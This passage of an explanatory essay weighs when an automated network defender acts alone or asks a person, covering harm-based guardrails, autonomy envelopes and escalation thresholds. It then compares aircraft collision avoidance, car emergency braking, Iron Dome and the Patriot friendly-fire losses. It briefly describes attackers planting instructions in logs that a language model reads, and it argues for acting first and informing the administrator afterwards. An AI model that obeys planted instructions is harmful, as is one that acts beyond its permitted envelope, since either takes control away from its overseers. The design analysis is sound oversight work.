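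*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) extends the idea, suggesting that a guardrail could also reject questions whose premises are almost impossible, because estimates based on them are unreliable. A network defender using this rule might reject every response to a completely new kind of attack because it judged the attack too improbable, though the rule may be sensible for a chatbot.

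In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a guardrail that withholds an AI system's output if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount compared with giving no output. The same comparison would help with the file server. After two alerts, isolating the server has a 20% chance of a loss above $250,000 and doing nothing has a 71% chance, so the guardrail would allow isolation even though the chance constraint ruled it out. However, Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding output is the cautious choice. They say that cases where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis, and that a system that acts needs a conservative default. Abstaining is normally risky for a defender under attack. Their safety argument also holds relative to what the data support, which may differ from the truth.

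### What a person can add

A person may know something that is missing from every model. Suppose the server can't be reconnected quickly, which rules out the reversible plan, but the payroll administrator knows whether the switch to the backup machine works. After one alert, leaving the server connected costs $33,000 on average. If the defender asks the administrator first, there is an 80% chance that the switch works and isolation costs $20,000, and a 20% chance that it doesn't and the server stays connected. The average cost is then $22,600, so the answer is worth about $10,400.

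Waiting for the answer reduces this value. Asking is worthwhile as long as a real intruder has less than about a 32% chance of completing the theft before the answer arrives. If the intruder has a 10% chance of completing it in each 20-minute period, the administrator has roughly an hour to reply.

After two alerts, the administrator's answer would no longer change the decision. Leaving the server connected costs $356,000 on average, so isolating it is better even if that costs $300,000. Waiting 20 minutes for approval would add about $44,500 in expected theft, so the defender should isolate the server and tell the administrator afterwards.

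It therefore makes little sense to require approval for every action, or only for actions expected to do more than a certain amount of harm. The defender should ask when a person's answer could change the decision. A person who sees only the defender's own probabilities and estimates of harm will usually agree with it, and adds little beyond taking responsibility and perhaps noticing an absurd result.

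People also have limited time. In Axelsson's example with about 100 false alarms a day, reviewing each for five minutes would take more than eight hours a day. Slankamenac warns that a company can automate the entire investigation and still have to wait for one person before responding. He would rather people set the policy and approve only the most important decisions.

### Autonomy envelopes and escalation thresholds

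Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) propose a way to divide the decisions in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a policy paper in the Canadian series Balsillie Papers. They start from what they call the "governance latency gap". A power grid may need to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds, but authorising this takes minutes or longer. People therefore must exercise most of their control when designing the system.

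Their first mechanism is the autonomy envelope, which lists what the defender may do without approval. It has four parts:

- permitted actions, such as isolating part of a network or limiting traffic;
- equipment that the defender must never alter automatically except under emergency authority, such as the relays that protect a power grid;
- time limits, after which a person has to renew the action;
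- a safe mode for when sensors fail or confidence drops.

The second is the escalation threshold, which determines when a person has to step in:

escalate if t > T, or confidence < τ_C, or risk > τ_R, or externality > τ_X

Here t is presumably how long the defender has acted on its own, and externality means the effect on other organisations. If any condition holds, the defender must request authorisation or switch to a mode with less authority. Yazdinejad and colleagues also want records that let outsiders reconstruct each decision, and agreements between neighbouring operators, because blocking a connection in one country may disrupt a grid in another.

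The envelope's main advantage is that part of it works even when the world model is wrong. If the defender's account has no permission to alter a relay, a mistaken prediction can't cause it to alter one. Slankamenac similarly argues that a language model will probably follow an instruction not to disable an administrator's account, but that if the rule really matters, the model shouldn't have permission to disable the account without an approval step. Restricting permissions also limits what an attacker can achieve by planting instructions in a log that the model reads. The drawback is that a forbidden action stays forbidden even in the rare case when it would be right.

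The escalation rule is weaker. It gives no values for its thresholds and doesn't account for the harm from waiting or for what a person could contribute. With τ_C at 90%, the defender would escalate after two alerts on the file server, at 89%, although isolation is the better choice under all five models. The rule also produces many requests because any one of its four conditions is enough to trigger escalation. If each condition were triggered needlessly in 10% of cases, independently of the others, the defender would escalate needlessly in 34% of cases. Yazdinejad and colleagues suggest measuring both false and missed escalations, which would reveal such problems, but they haven't tested the rule, and their power-grid case is a constructed scenario.

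Every request for approval also needs a deadline and a default action, because the person may be asleep. Doing nothing is a simple default, but an attacker can exploit it by striking at three in the morning. For the file server, a better default would be the temporary block on new connections. The defender could start the block when it sends the request and keep it until somebody replies or the time limit in the envelope runs out.

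## Aircraft, cars and air defence

Aircraft, cars and air-defence batteries already use predictions to choose actions within seconds. Some of these systems have been in service for more than a decade, so unlike the network planners described so far, they have a record of what they prevented and what they got wrong.

### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. Such accidents caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, so Lockheed Martin, the US Air Force and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control of the aircraft. It entered service in late 2014.

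Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at once, with a roll to wings level and then a 5g pull. It compares this path with a stored map of terrain heights. In simplified form, the predicted clearance is

m = min [ z(t) − H(x(t), y(t)) ], over all times t on the recovery path

where z is the aircraft's height and H is the height of the ground beneath it. The system takes over when m falls below a safety buffer, and stops when the aircraft is clear of the ground.

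The height lost in pulling out of a dive is roughly

v² (1 − cos θ) / ((n − 1) g)

for speed v, dive angle θ and a pull of n times gravity, g. Suppose an F-16 dives at 30° and 250 metres per second, so that it loses 125 metres of height every second. The roll takes one second and the buffer is 50 metres. (These figures are illustrative.) A 5g pull-out uses about 213 metres, so the system has to act 388 metres above flat ground, 3.1 seconds before impact. With a 2g pull it would have to act 8.2 seconds before impact. A pilot who was diving on purpose would often have pulled up in those extra five seconds, so a harder pull means fewer unnecessary interventions.

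Avoiding such interventions is an explicit design goal. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, a study by LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists three principles: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. According to the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, preventing collisions has the lowest priority, and the system does nothing if it can't determine whether acting would make things safer. For example, it switches itself off if it can't verify the aircraft's orientation, because a pull based on a wrong reading could fly the aircraft into the ground. The pilot can also override it.

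Preventing collisions comes last among the system's priorities because pilots turn off a collision-avoidance system that keeps interrupting them, which leaves them unprotected. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that after more than 2,000 automatic recoveries in the 2010 tests, engineers adjusted the trajectory predictions and height buffers, partly to reduce unneeded recoveries.

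Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither count is dated, so the current total may be higher. In one case, a student pilot passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre, and the system began the recovery before he regained consciousness and pulled harder himself. A count of saves doesn't show how many crashes the system failed to prevent, but in cases like this one the aircraft would almost certainly have crashed without it.

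Small civilian aircraft are harder to protect because their autopilots normally pull less than 2g, but their lower speed helps a great deal. At 60 metres per second, a 2g pull out of the same dive can start as late as about 4.3 seconds before impact. Aircraft that climb poorly can also turn away, so their systems compare at least three escape paths: straight ahead, left and right. LeClair and colleagues' experimental version made few unneeded interventions in 61 hours of flight tests, but the tests exposed critical deficiencies in its software.

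They propose judging such systems partly by a risk ratio, which regulators already use for collisions between aircraft:

risk ratio = collision risk with the system / collision risk without it

If 100 aircraft would have crashed without the system, but only four of them crash with it and the system causes one new crash, the ratio is 0.05. A crash the system causes counts the same as one it fails to prevent, but it doesn't rule the system out.

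### ACAS X

ACAS X, which the FAA developed to prevent collisions between aircraft, tells the pilot to climb, descend or limit a climb or descent. It predicts up to about 40 seconds ahead. Unlike Auto GCAS, which computes its predictions in flight, ACAS X does most of its planning on the ground, years before the flight.

Its designers treated the encounter as a Markov decision process with five state variables: the height difference between the aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the time until they come dangerously close horizontally, and the advisory now in force. A near collision has a very high cost. Issuing an advisory has a small one, and so does strengthening or reversing it, because needless or changing instructions disturb pilots and air traffic control. The computer starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards, one second at a time:

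Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′), summed over s′, with the minimum over a′

The transition function T includes random changes in both aircraft's vertical speeds and delays in the pilot's response. The results go into a table, so in flight ACAS X only has to look up the penalty for each advisory and interpolate between neighbouring entries.

The table assumes that the state is known, but position measurements contain errors. ACAS X therefore keeps a belief over possible states, and chooses the advisory with the lowest average cost:

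a* = the advisory with the lowest Σ b(s) · Q(s, a)

Suppose the other aircraft is either slightly above or slightly below. If it is above, the penalties (invented for this example) are 20 for descending, 60 for waiting a second and 300 for climbing. If it is below, the penalties for climbing and descending swap. With a 60% probability that it is above, descending has an average penalty of 132, more than the 60 for waiting, so ACAS X waits. With a 90% probability, the average penalty for descending falls to 48, so ACAS X tells the pilot to descend. It switches from waiting to descending at about 86%.

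The figure of 60 for waiting is too low if the measurements stay ambiguous, because it comes from a table that assumes perfect knowledge from the next second onwards. This probably does little harm in the air, where new measurements arrive about once a second whatever the advisory. A network defender often gets new information only by choosing to scan a machine or query a log, and a planner that made the same assumption would assign no value to doing either.

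### What formal verification found

The ACAS X table can be checked before anyone flies with it, but *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) calls direct verification infeasible because the table has 29,212,664 interpolation regions and at least half a trillion cases. Researchers instead used the laws of motion to work out where an advisory is safe, then compared the table with those safe regions.

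They treat each aircraft as a flat cylinder, as *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) explains. If the cylinder around an aircraft has radius r and half-height h, an advisory is safe when, at every future time t,

horizontal distance(t) > r, or height difference(t) > h

This version is easy to understand, but checking it is slow because it covers every future time. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) describes a second version that splits the space into separate cases and removes time from the formula, so a flight computer can evaluate it quickly. The original proof took hundreds of hours of human work, but the 2022 method derives such formulas automatically.

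The proof depends on assumptions about the pilot. Suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude, and one pilot has to gain 100 feet before they come too close. She climbs at 25 feet per second, starting five seconds after the advisory. If the advisory comes ten seconds ahead, she gains 125 feet, which is enough. If she takes eight seconds to react, she gains only 50. But if the other pilot starts the same climb at the same moment, the height difference stays at zero, so the 2021 work treats the encounter as a game in which the two pilots decide independently.

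In studies published in 2015 and 2017, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues compared the table's advice with their safety theorem and found cases where the two conflicted. The version they examined was still in development, and a conflict didn't always mean a collision, since a later advisory might still have separated the aircraft. But simulated encounters could easily have missed these faults. The method worked because a few equations describe how aircraft move, and nobody has comparable equations for how an order system behaves when it loses its file server.

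### Automatic emergency braking

An automatic emergency braking (AEB) system uses cameras, radar or both to predict whether the car will hit something, and brakes if the driver hasn't done so. The basic quantity is the time to collision, which at constant speeds is

TTC = d / v

where d is the gap and v is the closing speed. With a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, it is three seconds. If the car in front is braking at 6 metres per second squared, the real figure is 1.9 seconds, so a good system has to estimate acceleration as well.

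To avoid a stationary car while slowing at rate a, the system has to brake by the time TTC falls to v / (2a). With firm braking at 8 metres per second squared, and no delay in the brakes, that gives:

| Speed | Latest time to brake | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 0.8 s | 11 m |
| 62 mph | 1.7 s | 48 m |
| 90 mph | 2.5 s | 101 m |

A driver can wait longer to swerve than to brake. Moving two metres sideways takes about 0.9 seconds at any of these speeds, if the tyres allow a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared. At 30 mph the system can therefore delay braking until swerving is barely possible. At 62 mph it has to brake almost a second before that point, when an attentive driver may be about to change lanes. Pedestrians are harder still, because at 45 mph the car has to brake 1.3 seconds before it would hit them. Somebody walking covers almost two metres in that time,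 so the system may have to judge whether a person on the kerb will step out.

In a 2017 study, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, found that cars with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking (AEB) ran into the vehicle in front 50% less often than cars without either. A partnership between carmakers and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reported in 2025 that AEB cut such crashes by 46% in models from 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in models from 2021 to 2023.

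The record on pedestrians is weaker. In 2022 Cicchino found about 27% fewer pedestrian crashes, but no clear benefit on unlit roads at night. In the 2025 study, the reduction in crashes with pedestrians and cyclists was only 9%. These studies compare real drivers who were not assigned cars at random, and people who buy cars with safety equipment may drive differently, though the researchers adjusted for some of those differences.

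Nobody has an equally good figure for unneeded braking. In February 2022 NHTSA began investigating about 1.7 million Honda cars after 278 complaints of braking for no apparent reason. That is one complaint per 6,000 cars, but most drivers who feel a brief jolt won't write to a regulator. NHTSA has also received 18 complaints about certain Freightliner lorries, some of which stopped completely in a traffic lane, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. Other lorry drivers blamed bridge shadows and guardrails on bends. In all of these examples, the time-to-collision calculation would have been correct if there had been an obstacle.

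The US rule, issued by NHTSA in May 2024, requires new cars and light trucks to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, to brake automatically at up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians, and to detect pedestrians in the dark. The National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year. The main industry group sued in January 2025. It says the rule is practically impossible to meet with available technology and would make cars brake erratically, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. Carmakers have an interest in a weaker rule, but the braking times above suggest that the 62 mph requirement makes unneeded braking harder to avoid.

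On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, cars from the 2025 model year still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. Despite the title, the extension is only a proposal, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts a final rule. NHTSA has also asked for data on false-positive braking.

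### Rockets that air defence leaves alone

An unguided rocket follows a predictable path once its motor burns out. Israel's Iron Dome, in service since 2011, tracks each rocket by radar, predicts where it will land, and fires an interceptor only if the rocket threatens something worth protecting.

Without air resistance, a rocket launched at speed v and angle θ travels

R = v² sin(2θ) / g

Without drag or wind, a rocket launched at 400 metres per second and 45° would land about 16 kilometres away after 58 seconds. A 1% error in the measured speed would move the predicted impact by about 330 metres. Real systems also have to allow for drag and wind, but further radar measurements reduce the error while the rocket is in the air.

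The decision then follows the threshold rule for isolating a server. Suppose an interceptor costs $50,000 and a rocket that lands in a town does $10 million of damage on average. If interception is reliable, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of hitting the town is above 0.5%. If the error in the predicted landing point has a standard deviation of 150 metres, a rocket predicted to land 500 metres outside the town has about a 0.04% chance of reaching it, so the battery should not fire. At 300 metres the chance is 2.3%, and the battery should fire. A battery that is running out of interceptors should use a higher threshold, because an interceptor fired now may be needed later.

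According to the Israeli military, militants in Gaza fired about 1,500 rockets in eight days in November 2012. Iron Dome intercepted 421, about 875 fell in open areas and 58 landed in built-up areas. Critics have disputed how many of the interceptions destroyed a warhead. Even so, by these figures the system left most rockets alone, and few of those hit a town. An enemy can respond by firing more rockets at once, or by using guided rockets that change course after the battery has predicted their path.

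### The Patriot losses of 2003

The American Patriot system defends against both aircraft and missiles, so it has to identify what it is tracking. During the invasion of Iraq it shot down two friendly aircraft: a British Tornado on 23 March 2003, killing both crew, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

The British Ministry of Defence published its findings on the Tornado in 2004. The aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world. The battery sent a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The inquiry thought the Tornado's equipment had probably failed. The crew of the battery believed they were defending themselves and had about a minute to decide whether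 to fire. They had no wider picture to check against because the battery's own communications equipment hadn't arrived.

A more accurate flight path would not have helped much. The aircraft really was coming down towards the battery. What that meant depended on what it was:

expected harm = Σ P(k | evidence) · P(hit | path, k) · L, summed over the possible objects k

If k is a missile, the second probability is high. If it is a Tornado on its way home, it is practically zero.

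The missing reply was also weaker evidence than it looked. In an invented example, one tracked object in 10,000 is a hostile missile, and the computer recognises 99% of missiles but misclassifies one in 1,000 friendly aircraft as missiles. A missile classification is correct only 9% of the time. A missing reply raises that to 83% if 2% of friendly aircraft fail to answer, but only to 25% if 30% fail to answer.

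The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the identification system had performed poorly, which was no surprise because it had also done so in exercises. The board also criticised operating the system largely automatically, with crews who learned to trust the software. This approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 there were few missiles and about 41,000 aircraft sorties. Up to 60 Patriot units were deployed, and friendly aircraft came into their view millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually.

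Patriot had failed because of a bad prediction once before. In February 1991, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for about 100 hours, and a small rounding error had put its clock out by a third of a second. According to the US General Accounting Office, it looked for an incoming Scud missile nearly 700 metres from where it should have, and the missile killed 28 soldiers. A software update corrected the clock error, but identification errors have no such simple fix. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Military Times, 2026) reports that friendly fire also brought down three American F-15s over Kuwait in 2026, but gives no cause.

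### Why networks are harder

| System | What it predicts | How far ahead | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Recovery path and terrain | Seconds | One to three manoeuvres |
| ACAS X | Risk of a near collision | Up to about 40 seconds | A short list of advisories |
| AEB | Time to collision | One to three seconds | Warn, brake or wait |
| Iron Dome | Impact point | Up to a minute or so | Fire or wait |
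| Network defender | Spread of an attack and disruption from the response | Minutes to days | Dozens, even in a small simulated network |

Models of the physical systems consist mostly of physics, which doesn't change the way a computer network does when an administrator reconfigures it. The rest of the model can still go out of date, for example when somebody builds a mast that isn't in the terrain database. The short horizon leaves little time for errors to accumulate, and engineers can study each of the few choices thoroughly. ACAS X already needs half a trillion cases for five variables, so a table for CAGE-2, which has about 10³⁹ states, would be too large to build.

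Ground and air collisions also involve no opponent who studies a system such as Auto GCAS to find the approach it handles worst. Air defence does face opponents who adapt, which probably makes it the closest of the four to network defence.

The biggest difference may be that Auto GCAS can calculate the last safe moment to act, while a network defender usually can't. Auto GCAS can wait until a crash is nearly certain, when acting does almost no harm compared with not acting. A network defender rarely knows how close an intruder is to the documents. The intruder may have copied them already, or may be days away and looking at the wrong server. Doing nothing when unsure is a sensible default for an aircraft, which usually has a competent pilot and is in no danger of hitting the ground, but on a network with an intruder it gives the intruder more time.

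### What a network defender can borrow

Some losses on a network do have a last safe moment. An intruder needs access to the backup machine to delete the backups, so the defender could wait for the first sign of an attempt to gain that access and then cut only that connection. This works only if the attempt leaves a trace and the cut is faster than the deletion. If so, the defender avoids a good deal of unnecessary isolation.

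The idea of a nuisance budget carries over more easily. Lyons, Ho and colleagues list it among the key terms of their study of test pilots' trust in Auto GCAS, and it presumably means the number of unneeded interventions that pilots will tolerate. Slankamenac suggests a similar limit on false positives for isolations. A company should also count the outages the defender causes together with the attacks it fails to stop, as in the risk ratio for aircraft.

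The Patriot losses are relevant to the file server, where the main difficulty is telling an intruder from the new backup tool. Engineers may therefore gain more by connecting the defender to the company's list of approved software than by improving its simulator. The list helps only if it includes nearly all harmless programs, just as the Patriot's radio query helps only if friendly aircraft nearly always answer it.

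Researchers could also evaluate automated network defenders the way they evaluate AEB, by comparing many companies with and without one. If 2% of companies suffer a serious theft each year and the defender halves that, researchers with 1,000 companies in each group would expect 20 thefts without the defender and 10 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. With 3,000 in each group, they would expect 60 and 30, a difference of about three standard errors. Insurers who cover cyberattacks may already hold much of the data for a study that large.
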